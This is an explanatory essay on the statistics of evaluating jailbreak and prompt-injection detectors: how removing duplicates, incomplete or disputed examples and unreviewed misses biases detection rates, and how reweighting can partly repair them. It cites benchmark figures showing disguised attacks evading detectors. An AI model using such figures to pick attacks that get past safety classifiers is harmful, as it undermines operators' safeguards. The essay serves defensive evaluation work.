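Suppose a company logs 1,000 attack messages. People copied 600 of them from one popular template, and the other 400 are all different. A detector flags 280 of the 400. Curators then remove the duplicates, leaving one copy of the template and the 400 other messages. The detector flags about 70% of this set whether or not it catches the template. On the original 1,000 messages, it would flag 88% if it catches the template and 28% if it doesn't.

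All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The message-level rate is the share of all attack messages sent, including repeats, that the detector flags. The attack-level rate is the share of distinct attacks that it flags, counting each attack once however many people used it. Removing duplicates replaces the first rate with the second. A deduplicated set still has an example of every attack, unlike a set stripped of its most sensitive prompts, but it no longer shows how many copies of each attack there were.

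### How curators find copies

Comparing full texts is enough to find exact copies, and matching only part of the text also catches lightly edited ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a benchmark that tracks how attacks change, compares the first 150 characters of a prompt with those of 76 known templates. This works when the template's opening is unchanged, but it would miss a prompt with a new sentence added at the start. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) instead uses file compression to group similar texts and keeps one entry from each group. The method works because compressing two similar texts together takes little more space than compressing one.

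Paraphrases share few words, so curators look for them with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For BingoGuard's training data, Yin and colleagues grouped queries this way and kept one at random from each group. They also cut back over-represented topics and filtered for quality, and together these steps reduced about 221,000 queries from the sources they list to 35,575.

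The number of duplicates depends heavily on how similar two texts must be to count as copies. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured this for AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. At a similarity threshold of 0.99, just over 11% of the requests had a match elsewhere in the list. At 0.95, over 45% did, and at 0.85, about 89% did. In an equally large sample of school maths problems, only about 6% had a match at 0.85.

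These percentages don't show how many requests would remain after deduplication. At 0.85, about 460 requests have a match, but they could form anything from a single group to about 230 pairs, so a deduplicated AdvBench would have between about 60 and 290 requests.

Curators also have to decide which part of an attack to compare. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined a released set of attacks that repeated the same underlying request with different endings. To test whether detectors could handle other requests, the team built a new set that applies the same technique to 850 requests. The new set has 850 distinct examples if curators compare requests, but only one if they compare techniques. The old set has one either way. Even 850 overstates the number of distinct requests, since 520 of them came from AdvBench, where many requests overlap.

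### How much disappears

Deduplication can remove most of a dataset. For *Jailbreak-R1*, a project that trained a language model to write attacks, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) filtered 82,100 machine-written prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset down to a list of 4,927 harmful goals. They removed the other 94% for poor quality or duplication, and the published table doesn't separate the two reasons. It labels the original 82,100 as unique, so the filter probably removed paraphrases and weak prompts, not exact copies. The filtering didn't distort any detection rate, because the team was training an attacker. In a test set, combining the two reasons would be a problem, because nobody could tell which of the removed prompts were duplicates and restore them.

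Other teams pool datasets, which can bring duplicates back. In *SoK*, a review of research on prompt security, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled JailbreakDB, which contains 445,752 attack prompts from 48 sources. They trace several sources to other releases. For example, the Safe-RLHF prompts match a list that another project had already deduplicated. But they give no figure for overlap among the 48 sources in their description of the corpus or in its source tables.

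JailbreakDB has 515 of AdvBench's 520 requests, so its cleaning must have left in most of the near-duplicates that Golchin and Wetter found. Several of JailbreakDB's other sources are attack methods, which disguise requests from existing lists, so the same request could easily appear many times in different disguises.

Two of the sources supply 58% of the prompts. To stop large sources from dominating, Hong and colleagues advise people who test defences to sample as evenly as possible across sources, report a result for each, and average those results without weighting. This is better than pooling all the prompts, but it gives too much weight to prompts from very small sources. The largest source has 134,778 prompts and the smallest has three, so each of those three would count about 45,000 times as much as a prompt from the largest. Excluding very small sources from the average would help.

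### Which way the estimate moves

Read as a message-level rate, the 70% in the opening example is 18 points too low if the detector flags the template and 42 points too high if it doesn't. Researchers disagree about which error is more likely in practice. Golchin and Wetter argue that duplicates make models look safer than they are, because many entries test the same harmful intention in nearly the same words. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* notes that 24 AdvBench entries ask how to make a bomb, and that a model might refuse them all or answer them all. In general, duplicates can bias the estimate in either direction, as this example shows, but Golchin and Wetter's claim is a fair description of AdvBench, where the models they tested refused nearly everything in its original wording.

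Real traffic gives some idea of the size of the difference. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) published about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing them. Many users pasted in attack templates they had found online. The seven most prominent templates appeared 9,845 times. Zhao and colleagues counted a use as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the chatbot's answer.

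Their counts give an attack success rate of 52% per message and 55% per template, so removing the copies would have made little difference here. Averaging over users changes the estimate more, to about 44% if every user of a template had that template's average success rate. The template with the most users (531) worked 16% of the time, and they sent it about four times each. The template with the most messages worked 62% of the time, and its 211 users sent it about 18 times each. People may keep using templates that work, in which case the number of copies is related to success.

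### When removing copies is right

Copies that appear in both the training and test data are a serious problem because a detector can score well by remembering them. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, studied detectors that look for passwords and keys left in program code. In the standard dataset, 69% of the 97,479 samples had an exact copy. The researchers trained and tested several models on part of this dataset under three conditions. The table shows the detection rates of a random forest, which is a fairly simple model, and GraphCodeBERT, a neural network pretrained on code.

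| Test samples | Random forest | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| All, including copies | 86% | 98% |
| One of each exact copy, plus the rest | 71% | 96% |
| Only those with no close match | 56% | 92% |

Memorisation probably explains much of the drop, but the test samples also change from row to row. If the copied samples were easier to begin with, removing them would lower the score of even a detector that had memorised nothing. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) avoids this problem by keeping the test set fixed and adding parts of it to the training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised the F1 scores of models that detect vulnerable code by 0.08 to 0.11. The same study found data leakage in 57% of the papers it reviewed on language models and security.

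Researchers who test prompt detectors have started to check for overlap between test and training data. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) accepts a data source only if at most 5% of its held-out prompts share a run of 13 words with the training data, and at most 5% have a close match by embedding. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that 10.5% of the prompts in its collection had exact copies in another dataset, all of them harmless. Such leakage could make a false-positive rate look too low without affecting the detection rate.

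The copies can be removed from the training data instead of the test set, as Yin and colleagues did. This prevents memorisation without changing the test's mix of examples.

Copies also make an estimate look more precise than it is. In the opening example, the usual formula gives the 88% a margin of error of 2 points, because it treats all 600 copies as separate evidence. If another template becomes popular next month and the detector misses it, the rate could drop to 28%. When a detector gives the same verdict on every copy in a cluster, a standard correction is

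effective sample size = (number of messages)² / (sum of the squared cluster sizes).

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / (600² + 400), or about 2.8, so the 1,000 messages predict future traffic about as well as three unrelated ones would. The 401 distinct attacks give a margin of error of 4.5 points, which is reasonable for the attack-level rate if new attacks resemble the old ones.

An evaluator can also keep the copies and calculate the margin of error differently. Hong and colleagues estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their 100 test prompts, keeping each prompt's results together. An evaluator could resample whole clusters of near-copies in the same way.

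Correcting for duplicates matters most when a test finds no successful attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks against each of several models, and none worked reliably on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They corrected for redundant attacks when estimating the cost of finding one that did. If 1,000 unrelated attacks all fail, the share of such attacks that work is probably below 0.3%. If the 1,000 amount to only 100 different attacks, that limit rises to about 3%.

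### When it hides a risk

If the detector in the opening example misses the template, 72% of the month's attack messages get through. In the deduplicated set, this counts as one miss among 121, and nothing shows that 600 messages used the template. The operator could probably block it in an afternoon, but would first have to know that it was common.

The detector can also flag some variants in a cluster and miss others. Suppose a cluster has 50 versions of an attack and the detector flags 45, so an attacker who tries all 50 is certain to get through. If a curator keeps one version at random, there is a 90% chance that the detector flags it and therefore appears to stop the attack. If the curator keeps five, there is still a 58% chance that the detector flags them all.

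Near-identical prompts can have different outcomes. Even the most successful of the seven WildChat templates failed 29% of the time, because users attached different requests to it and the underlying models changed. Keeping only one example of that template would have recorded either a success or a failure.

Timm and colleagues' results show why a defender and an attacker might count attacks differently. When experts guided the choice of attacks, 385 of 500 worked reliably against Grok 4.5 in at least one area, compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones. The experts relied on a small set of effective techniques, so their successful attacks certainly don't represent 385 separate weaknesses. A developer deciding what to repair would want the smaller, deduplicated count. But the full count better reflects how easy it is to find an attack that works, and deduplication would discard that information.

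### Restoring the counts

Of all the losses in curation, this is the easiest to undo. If curators draw one example at random from each cluster and publish the cluster's original size, anyone can estimate the message-level rate by weighting each example by that size, a simple case of reweighting:

estimated message-level rate = (total size of the clusters whose example the detector flags) / (total size of all clusters).

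In the opening example, the template counts 600 times and every other attack counts once. The estimate is 880 out of 1,000 if the detector flags the template and 280 out of 1,000 if it doesn't. Both estimates match the share of the original messages that the detector flags.

The method also works on average when verdicts vary within a cluster. In a cluster of 600, each message has a one in 600 chance of being kept and counts 600 times if it is, so on average it counts once. Suppose the detector flags 450 of the 600 template messages, which makes the true message-level rate 730 out of 1,000, or 73%. The estimate is 88% if curators keep a flagged message, which happens three times out of four, and 28% if they keep an unflagged one. These estimates average 73%, but any single estimate is either 15 points too high or 45 points too low.

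Keeping more examples from large clusters makes the estimate much more precise. With one example from the template cluster, the estimate has a standard error of 26 points. With 20 examples, each weighted by 30, the standard error falls to about 6 points, and the test set grows by only 19 prompts.

The version kept from each cluster needs to be drawn at random. A curator who keeps the clearest or most typical version may be choosing the one that is easiest to detect, and weighting would then multiply that error by the size of the cluster. Curators also need to record cluster sizes before deleting anything, and to keep duplicates separate from prompts they remove for quality or sensitivity.

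Cluster sizes are useful only if they reflect how often people use an attack. In WildChat they do, at least for that service's users at that time. The 24 bomb requests in AdvBench reflect how its builders compiled the list, so they don't show that 5% of harmful requests are about bombs. JailbreakDB's second-largest source, with 125,494 prompts, is named after an automated rewriting method, which can produce as many prompts as its operator wants. Weighting by size would give that method more than a quarter of the total weight, even if no real attacker had ever used it.

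## What happens when incomplete or disputed examples are dropped?

To score a detector on an example, an evaluator needs the text, a label marking it harmful or harmless, and the detector's classification. Complete-case analysis means scoring only the examples that have all three. Medical researchers do the same when they leave out patients without a test result or a confirmed diagnosis. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this approach for prostate screening.

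Safety records are incomplete for many reasons. A language model may refuse to write a prompt or write an unusable one, and a conversation may break off halfway. Annotators may quit or disagree about the label. A provider may block a request before the detector replies, or a judge may return text without a verdict. Complete-case analysis, which drops the incomplete records, gives the right rate on average if these failures are unrelated to how the detector would have performed. BELLS-O is well suited to testing this condition because Waibl and colleagues published unusually detailed counts.

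### Translations that failed the quality check

Waibl and colleagues planned 6,480 prompts for BELLS-O's jailbreak set, but 74 translations into languages with little training data are missing. These make up only about 1% of the planned set, but about a tenth of the planned translations into these languages. The team attributes the failures to models' weakness in these languages.

Language can't be the whole explanation. Of the 74 missing prompts, 73 are harmful and one is harmless, which gives failure rates of 11.8% for harmful requests and 1% for harmless ones. If only the language mattered, about ten of the 100 harmless requests should have failed, and a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The translating model may have softened harmful requests, or the check may have been stricter about preserving harmful meaning.

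The loss hardly affects the overall score. If GPT-5.2 had missed all 73 lost prompts, the share of harmful prompts it flagged would fall from 84.4% to 83.3% across the whole set, but from 88.8% to 78.4% in the translated group. Deleting garbled translations is defensible because they aren't much of an attack, but the test no longer shows whether a detector would catch the same requests written properly by a fluent speaker.

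### Replies without a verdict

Many detectors in BELLS-O are general-purpose language models told to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. Sometimes they write a refusal instead, or reach the length limit before giving a label. Waibl and colleagues exclude these replies, along with unreadable ones and provider errors. If the provider's own filter blocks the request or the reply, they count that as a harmful verdict.

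On the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, 19 systems each received 21,277 prompts. (Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an AI system will read.) Providers blocked 9,017 of the roughly 404,000 requests, and another 8,734 replies had no usable verdict:

| Reason for exclusion | Replies | On harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Written refusal | 5,228 | 99 |
| Cut off before a label | 2,795 | 1,141 |
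| Unreadable | 685 | 193 |
| Provider error | 26 | 26 |

The excluded replies are only 2.2% of the total, but 86% of them came from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Claude Sonnet 4.5. gpt-oss-20b wrote a refusal instead of a verdict on 27% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts are not missing completely at random.

The next table shows rates under three scoring rules for the 5,507 harmful prompts in the in-house jailbreak set. The first column of rates comes from the benchmark, and the other two are calculated from its counts.

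| Detector | Prompts without a verdict | Excluded | Counted as missed | Counted as flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,294 | 70.0% | 53.6% | 77.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 0 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59 | 62.7% | 62.0% | 63.1% |

The choice of rule for written refusals moves gpt-oss-20b from first place to last. It also changes the gap between gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, whose detection rate across the four jailbreak datasets is 18.5 points higher if written refusals are excluded and 11.1 points higher if they count as blocks.

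The right way to count a missing verdict depends on what the operator's software does when it can't read one. If it lets the message through, a missing verdict on a harmful prompt is a miss. If it blocks the message, the harmful prompt is caught, but harmless messages without a verdict become false alarms. Excluding replies without a verdict shows how often a detector is right when it answers, which no operator experiences directly. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge this and consider a detector useless in practice if it fails to answer one message in five, even if its other answers are accurate. On plain requests, gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict for 19.7%, and the number of missing verdicts ranged from 260 to 299 out of 1,400 across identical runs.

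Missing verdicts can distort false-positive rates even more. On one prompt-injection dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a verdict for only 562 of 1,367 harmless prompts, mostly because its replies ran past the length limit. The published false-positive rate is 1.2%. If an operator's software blocked every message that had no verdict, the rate would be about 59%.

Counting a provider's block as a harmful verdict is reasonable because the block does stop the message, but the score then describes the whole service, not just the model. Google's filters blocked about 42 of the 100 requests on harm to minors before Gemini 2.5 Flash could classify them. Its detection rate in that category is 97%, but would be about 55% if blocks counted as misses. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the blocks come from Anthropic's separate safety classifiers. Counting them raises its false-positive rate on the jailbreak tests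 to 14.4%, from 3.5% when Waibl and colleagues exclude them.

### Borderline requests

Waibl and colleagues also left borderline material out of the two content-moderation sets. Two of the researchers had to approve every request as unambiguously harmful or harmless, and the team set its automatic filters to risk discarding acceptable examples rather than keeping unsuitable ones. Apart from the 74 translations, they didn't record how many candidates they rejected, so the share of the original material that was borderline is unknown.

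The leading specialised detectors have false-positive rates below 1% on the remaining harmless requests. But the jailbreak test includes harmless requests worded like attacks, such as an ordinary question inside an elaborate role-play, and the specialised detectors' median false-positive rate on that test is 50.4%.

These figures come from different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of removing borderline requests. Only one of the five specialised jailbreak detectors, Lakera Guard, was also included in the content-moderation test. The disguised requests are also harmless in intent, so they are unusual rather than borderline.

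Comparing the same detector on both tests is more informative. The in-house jailbreak set contains up to nine disguised versions of each of 100 harmless requests from the moderation set. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate is 20.3% on the plain harmless requests and 53.6% on the disguised ones. For Ministral 3B it rises from 1.7% to 40.7%, and for GPT-5.2 from 0.3% to 7.8%. A very low false-positive rate on clear-cut requests is therefore a poor guide to the rate on harmless requests that look suspicious. Waibl and colleagues expect borderline requests to raise false-positive rates too, but didn't measure this.

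Leaving out borderline requests can also hide the false alarms that a strict setting causes. Qwen3Guard-8B, the leading detector on plain requests, labels each request "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Counting "controversial" as harmful raises its detection rate from 82.3% to 94.9%, and the detector still flags none of the 300 harmless requests. On real traffic, that setting would presumably also flag many messages that reasonable people consider acceptable, but the test contains no such messages.

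A benchmark can keep disputed examples without assigning them a correct answer. In the 2025 predecessor, Mariaccia and colleagues kept borderline prompts as a separate class and reported how often each system flagged them. They considered a moderate rate ideal. An operator could use these rates to choose a setting, even while disagreeing about individual prompts.

### When annotators disagree

Annotators sometimes disagree about an example even though each of them finds it clear. Earlier work on hate speech and sentiment found that removing such examples can raise test accuracy. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that this removes the most challenging examples and hides opinions that users still hold. A detector in use will continue to receive the same kinds of messages.

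Their method doesn't restore deleted examples. It keeps the test set and scores a classifier against each annotator's stable opinion instead of the majority's. To separate real disagreement from carelessness, it uses cases in which someone rated the same item twice. Let *r* be the share of these repeats in which the two answers differ, and *p* the chance that a single answer differs from the person's usual one. For a yes-or-no question,

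*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

If a share *q* of annotators call a comment toxic, the estimated share whose stable opinion is "toxic" is

(*q* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*).

Suppose six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic. In a large public dataset of online comments, people rating similarly disputed comments contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* is about 17.6% and the estimated share who consider the comment toxic rises from 60% to about 65%. The other 35% still count as disagreeing with a decision to flag it.

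Gordon and colleagues applied this to a real toxicity classifier and measured its ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Evaluating the classifier against stable individual opinions instead of majority labels lowered its AUC from 0.973 to 0.726 and its detection rate from 82.7% to 49.9%.

Most of that drop reflects disagreement among people, since a classifier that always matched the majority would have an AUC of only 0.734. The correction is also rough. On 577 comments that some annotators had rated at least three times, it brought the estimated accuracy only 27.4% closer to the value based on those repeated ratings.

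People disagree about toxicity more than they do about many other questions. When Gordon and colleagues applied the method to choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word, the imaginary classifier's accuracy was still 99.7%. Requests for nerve gas are probably closer to the word-meaning task, while hate speech and political persuasion are closer to toxicity.

Disagreement rates in recent safety research show how much material a rule requiring agreement could remove. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people chose whether an AI system should allow, warn, review or refuse, and disagreed on 4,032 of 27,819 decisions (14.5%). A model's separate assessment differed from both people's choices on another 932. The team sent all 4,964 cases to an adjudicator instead of dropping them. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), each pair of language models used as annotators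 gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the samples from BeaverTails, an existing dataset.

Suppose annotators dispute 14.5% of a test's harmful examples, and a detector flags 65% of the disputed examples and 95% of the rest. Dropping the disputed examples would raise the detector's published detection rate from about 91% to 95%. The 65% is invented, and measuring the real figure would require running detectors on both disputed and undisputed examples.

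Disputed examples aren't a random selection either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that annotators' demographics predicted much of their disagreement in DICES, a safety dataset. Dropping disputed examples could therefore remove the requests that one group finds harmful and another doesn't.

When automated judges label the answers, writing quality can also affect which ones are dropped. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared two judges on answers from 16 small language models. The judges agreed on 75% of the labels on one benchmark and 81% on another, and their disagreements were enough to destabilise the models' safety rankings. Most disagreements involved an "ambiguous" label, which was especially common for poorly written answers. If an evaluator dropped the ambiguous answers, weaker models would lose more of their results, and the models would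 no longer be compared on the same prompts.

One solution is to publish the disagreement as part of the label. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) combines the verdicts of three safety classifiers into five levels, with the top and bottom levels reserved for unanimous verdicts. Readers can then score a detector with or without the disputed examples in the middle levels. This wouldn't reveal harmful examples that all three classifiers wrongly label as safe, so people still need to review a sample of the unanimous cases.

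### Counting only the mistakes that someone checked

In ordinary traffic, nobody knows in advance which messages are harmful. If reviewers check only the messages a detector flags, they find its false alarms but none of the harmful messages it missed. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as a typical case. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men with high PSA levels, so they seldom learn which men with low levels have cancer.

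Begg and Greenes published a correction method in 1983. It uses the share of harmful messages among those reviewed to estimate the number among those not reviewed, with separate estimates for flagged and unflagged messages. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 messages, and reviewers check all 500 plus a random 475 of the 9,500 it didn't flag.

| Detector's verdict | Messages | Reviewed | Harmful among reviewed | Estimated harmful in total |
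|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 475 | 5 | 100 |

Complete-case analysis uses only the reviewed messages and gives a detection rate of 400 out of 405, or 98.8%. The five misses come from a review of one-twentieth of the unflagged messages, so they represent an estimated 100 misses among all unflagged messages. This lowers the detection rate to 400 out of 500, or 80%. The same correction lowers the false-positive rate from 100 out of 570 (17.5%) to 100 out of 9,500 (1.1%).

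The correction can be large. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a needle test for breast cancer, it lowered the estimated detection rate from 97% to 86%. Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* describes a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

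The method assumes that labels are missing at random, meaning that among messages with the same verdict, the chance of review doesn't depend on whether the message is harmful. Choosing messages for review at random guarantees this. If the 475 reviewed messages instead came from user complaints and included 50 harmful ones, the correction would estimate 1,000 misses and a detection rate of 29%, even though the true rate was 80%. The correction would overestimate the detection rate if reviewers skipped messages in languages they couldn't read and misses were more common among those messages.

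Even a random sample gives an unstable estimate when misses are rare. In the example, the corrected detection rate would be 91% if the reviewers had happened to find two harmful messages instead of five, and 71% if they had found eight. The simulations in the PSA paper concern this problem. Reviewing more unflagged messages helps, and reviewers can also sample more heavily among messages that scored just below the detector's threshold, provided they record the scores and apply the correction separately to each score range.

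The correction can't be made unless someone reviews at least some unflagged messages. Sometimes reviewers have chosen what to check using information they didn't record. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, study a similar problem in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge releases them. Judges may rely on impressions that aren't in the file, so the outcomes are missing not at random.

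Their approach relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If courts assign cases at random, the lenient judges' decisions reveal outcomes for the kinds of defendants that stricter judges would have detained. A company could likewise assign unflagged messages at random to reviewers who differ in how readily they investigate. An exact answer requires a further assumption that Chen and colleagues consider too strong, and without it the data give only a range. Choosing the messages for review by lottery is simpler than this approach.

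## Can reweighting repair the estimate?

Reweighting gives some released examples more weight than others so that the released set matches the target population on recorded features. Pollsters do this when too few young people answer a survey. An outsider can do it without seeing the removed examples if they know how many of each kind the curators removed. But reweighting corrects only the error from the changed mix of examples, which may be the smaller part of the total error.

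Suppose each of the 1,000 prompts in the running example is either direct, stating the harmful request plainly, or disguised, hiding it. The curators removed disguised prompts much more often than direct ones.

| Class | Collected | Removed | Released | Flagged among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 650 | 50 | 600 | 570 (95%) |
| Disguised | 350 | 150 | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 720 (90%) |

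Disguised prompts make up 35% of the collection but only 25% of the release. The detector catches them less often than other prompts, so the published detection rate of 90% is too high.

### Calculating the weights

Post-stratification takes the detection rate in each class and averages the rates using the classes' shares of the target population:

estimated rate = 0.65 × 95% + 0.35 × 75% = 88.0%.

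Inverse-probability weighting starts from individual prompts. Each released prompt counts as 1/*π*, where *π* is its chance of release. A direct prompt's chance was 600/650, so it counts 650/600 or about 1.08 times. A disguised prompt counts 350/200 or 1.75 times. The estimate is

estimated rate = (sum of the weights of the flagged prompts) / (number of prompts in the target population),

which is (570 × 650/600 + 150 × 350/200) / 1,000 = (617.5 + 262.5) / 1,000, or 88.0% again. The two methods always agree when the evaluator estimates the chance of release from the class counts. Inverse-probability weighting can also use finer information, such as a separate chance for every prompt.

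The idea goes back to Horvitz and Thompson's *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952). Like weighting by cluster size, it works because each prompt counts once on average. In the original method, the survey's design fixed the probabilities in advance, as Kang and Schafer explain in *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008), but someone weighting a red-team dataset usually has to estimate them.

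### What the weights can't correct

The true rate is 82%, because the detector would flag only 40 of the 50 removed direct prompts and 60 of the 150 removed disguised ones. Reweighting removes 2 of the 8 points of error. The other 6 remain because, within each class, the detector would flag a smaller share of the removed prompts than of the kept ones. Reweighting is accurate only if the detector would flag 95% of the removed direct prompts and 75% of the removed disguised ones, or 160 in total, but it would flag 100.

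Reweighting gives the right answer on average if removal depends only on recorded features, which makes the data missing at random, and if every kind of example has some chance of release. The first condition fails here because, within each class, the curators removed the prompts that were harder to detect.

Reweighting can also make an estimate worse. If the detector would flag all 50 removed direct prompts and 146 of the removed disguised ones, the true rate is 91.6%. The reweighted estimate is still 88.0%, so reweighting increases the error from 1.6 percentage points to 3.6.

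Researchers can measure how much of the bias a recorded feature explains only when they know the true value. Pan and Pan (2026) created such a case in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. To test whether a language model's written reasoning determines its answer, they altered a step and checked whether the answer changed to match. Some researchers report such results only for problems the model originally got right. Pan and Pan used arithmetic tasks where a program could compute the correct answer after any change, so they could score all 1,000 problems. For GLM-5.3, restricting the score to problems the model originally got right raised it by 7.4 points.

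Problems with more operations tend to be harder, and differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of that gap. The rest arose among problems with the same number of operations, so weighting by that number can't correct it.

Even 42.8% may overstate what reweighting would correct. In the running example, the same calculation attributes 42% of the error to the mix of classes, but reweighting removes only 25% of the error. Reweighting has to use the detector's 75% rate on the released disguised prompts because outsiders don't know its rate on all 350, which is 60%.

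*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) reports a more extreme result from a simulation of models that predict heart disease when only some patients have been tested. The decision to test depended on a recorded measurement and another factor. Across ten runs with 30,000 training observations each, weights based on the recorded measurement alone didn't improve the model at all. With weights that also used the other factor, the model no longer ranked patients in the wrong order, and its AUC rose to 0.638.

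### Recording difficulty before removal

The category of harm is often the only feature available for reweighting, but it may be a poor guide to which prompts a detector misses. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* uses difficulty instead. This 2025 benchmark rewrites existing prompts in different writing styles, and rewriting failed more often at some levels of difficulty than at others. To correct for this, it groups the original prompts by the evaluated models' average score, then gives each group its original share of the total. This is possible because all the original prompts are still available.

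Red-team curators could do something similar by running a reference detector on the whole collection before removing anything. They would then publish how many prompts it flagged and missed among those they released and those they removed. The counts for the running example might look like this:

| Reference detector's verdict | Removed | Released | Released prompts flagged by the detector under test |
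|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 750 | 705 (94%) |
| Missed | 100 | 50 | 15 (30%) |

The estimate is now 94% of 850 plus 30% of 150, which is 844 out of 1,000, or 84.4%. This is much closer to the true 82% than the class-based estimate of 88.0%. The reference detector improves the estimate only if its mistakes are similar to those of the detector under test. The leading detectors in BELLS-O did make similar mistakes.

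### Missing categories and large weights

If the curators delete all 350 disguised prompts and release all 650 direct ones, the weight for disguised prompts would be 350 divided by zero, which is undefined. An analyst can still produce an estimate by dropping the empty class or merging it with the other one, but this amounts to assuming that the detector handles disguised prompts as well as direct ones. The estimate would be 610 out of 650, or 93.8%, which is almost 12 points too high.

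Broad categories can hide the same problem. A biosecurity category might contain textbook questions and detailed laboratory protocols. If the curators remove every protocol, the category still has released examples, so an analyst can calculate a weight for it, but the weight only makes the textbook questions count more.

If a few examples of each kind remain, the estimate can be right on average but very imprecise. Suppose the curators release the same 600 direct prompts and only ten of the 350 disguised ones, chosen at random. Each disguised prompt then counts 35 times. The estimate is about 86% if the detector flags seven of the ten and about 90% if it flags eight. The margin of error is about 9.5 points, compared with 2.4 when 200 disguised prompts are available.

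An approximate formula for the loss of precision is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If 200 of the 800 released prompts are disguised, the reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 760 equally weighted prompts. If only ten of 610 released prompts are disguised, it is about as precise as one from 77. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate less variable but moves it back towards the uncorrected figure.

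Small errors in the estimated chance of release also matter more when that chance is low. If an analyst thinks it is 2% when it is really 4%, the affected prompts count twice as much as they should. Kang and Schafer point out that survey designers normally choose sampling probabilities that avoid such large weights, but can't choose how likely people are to respond.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends selecting evaluation items by a lottery in which every item has a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. It argues that the labelled data can't confirm assumptions about any other selection process. A lottery would suit a team that wants a shorter benchmark, or one with many moderately sensitive prompts that is willing to publish some of them. If every prompt had at least a 20% chance of release, no weight would exceed five. A lottery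 isn't an option for prompts that are too dangerous to publish at all.

### Doubly robust estimation

An alternative to weighting is imputation, which means predicting the missing verdicts from recorded features. Doubly robust estimation combines the two. Let *m* be the predicted chance that the detector flags a prompt, and let *D* be 1 if it actually does and 0 if not. Then

estimated rate = [sum of *m* over all prompts + sum of (*D* − *m*)/*π* over released prompts] / (number of prompts).

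The second sum uses the released prompts to correct the predictions. The corrections average to zero if the predictions are right, even when the weights are wrong, and they make up for bad predictions if the weights are right.

For example, suppose an analyst correctly predicts that the detector flags 95% of direct prompts but guesses 50% for disguised ones. The predictions add up to 792.5 flagged prompts. Among the released disguised prompts, the detector flags 50 more than predicted. Multiplying those 50 by their weight of 1.75 adds 87.5, which brings the total to 880, or 88.0% again.

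The estimate is still 6 points too high. *Doubly robust Thompson sampling for linear payoffs* (2021) states that the doubly robust method is valid only if the data are missing at random. The method therefore can't correct for features that nobody recorded, even though only one of its two models has to be correct.

Reweighting may not help much when the models are imperfect either. Kang and Schafer simulated data in which half the values were missing and both the weighting model and the prediction model were somewhat wrong. Each model's output correlated at about 0.9 with the correct model's, and standard checks gave little cause for concern. None of the doubly robust methods they tried, which combine the two models, beat simply predicting the missing values, so they concluded that two wrong models are no better than one in at least some settings.

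### Heckman's selection model

Other methods try to correct for unrecorded reasons for removal. The best known comes from labour economics, where analysts estimating what women could earn have wages only for those with jobs. Women who could earn more are more likely to take a job, so the available wages aren't typical. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman (working paper 1977, journal article 1979) showed that this bias is equivalent to leaving a variable out of the analysis, and corrected for it by estimating that variable and including it.

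To apply the model to a detector, let the outcome be the detector's score for a prompt. The score depends on recorded features *x* and on unrecorded factors. The curators' decision depends on features *w* and on unrecorded factors of its own, and the two sets of unrecorded factors may be related. Technical detail, for instance, could make curators more likely to remove a prompt and also lower its score. In the notation of SAS's *The QLIM Procedure*, a software manual, the average score of released prompts is

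*xβ* + *ρσλ*(*wγ*), where *λ* = *φ*/*Φ*.

Here *β* and *γ* are the coefficients of the features, *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of unrecorded factors, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the unrecorded factors that affect the score. *φ* and *Φ* are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. The correction term *λ* is large for prompts that had little chance of release. If *ρ* is zero, no correction is needed.

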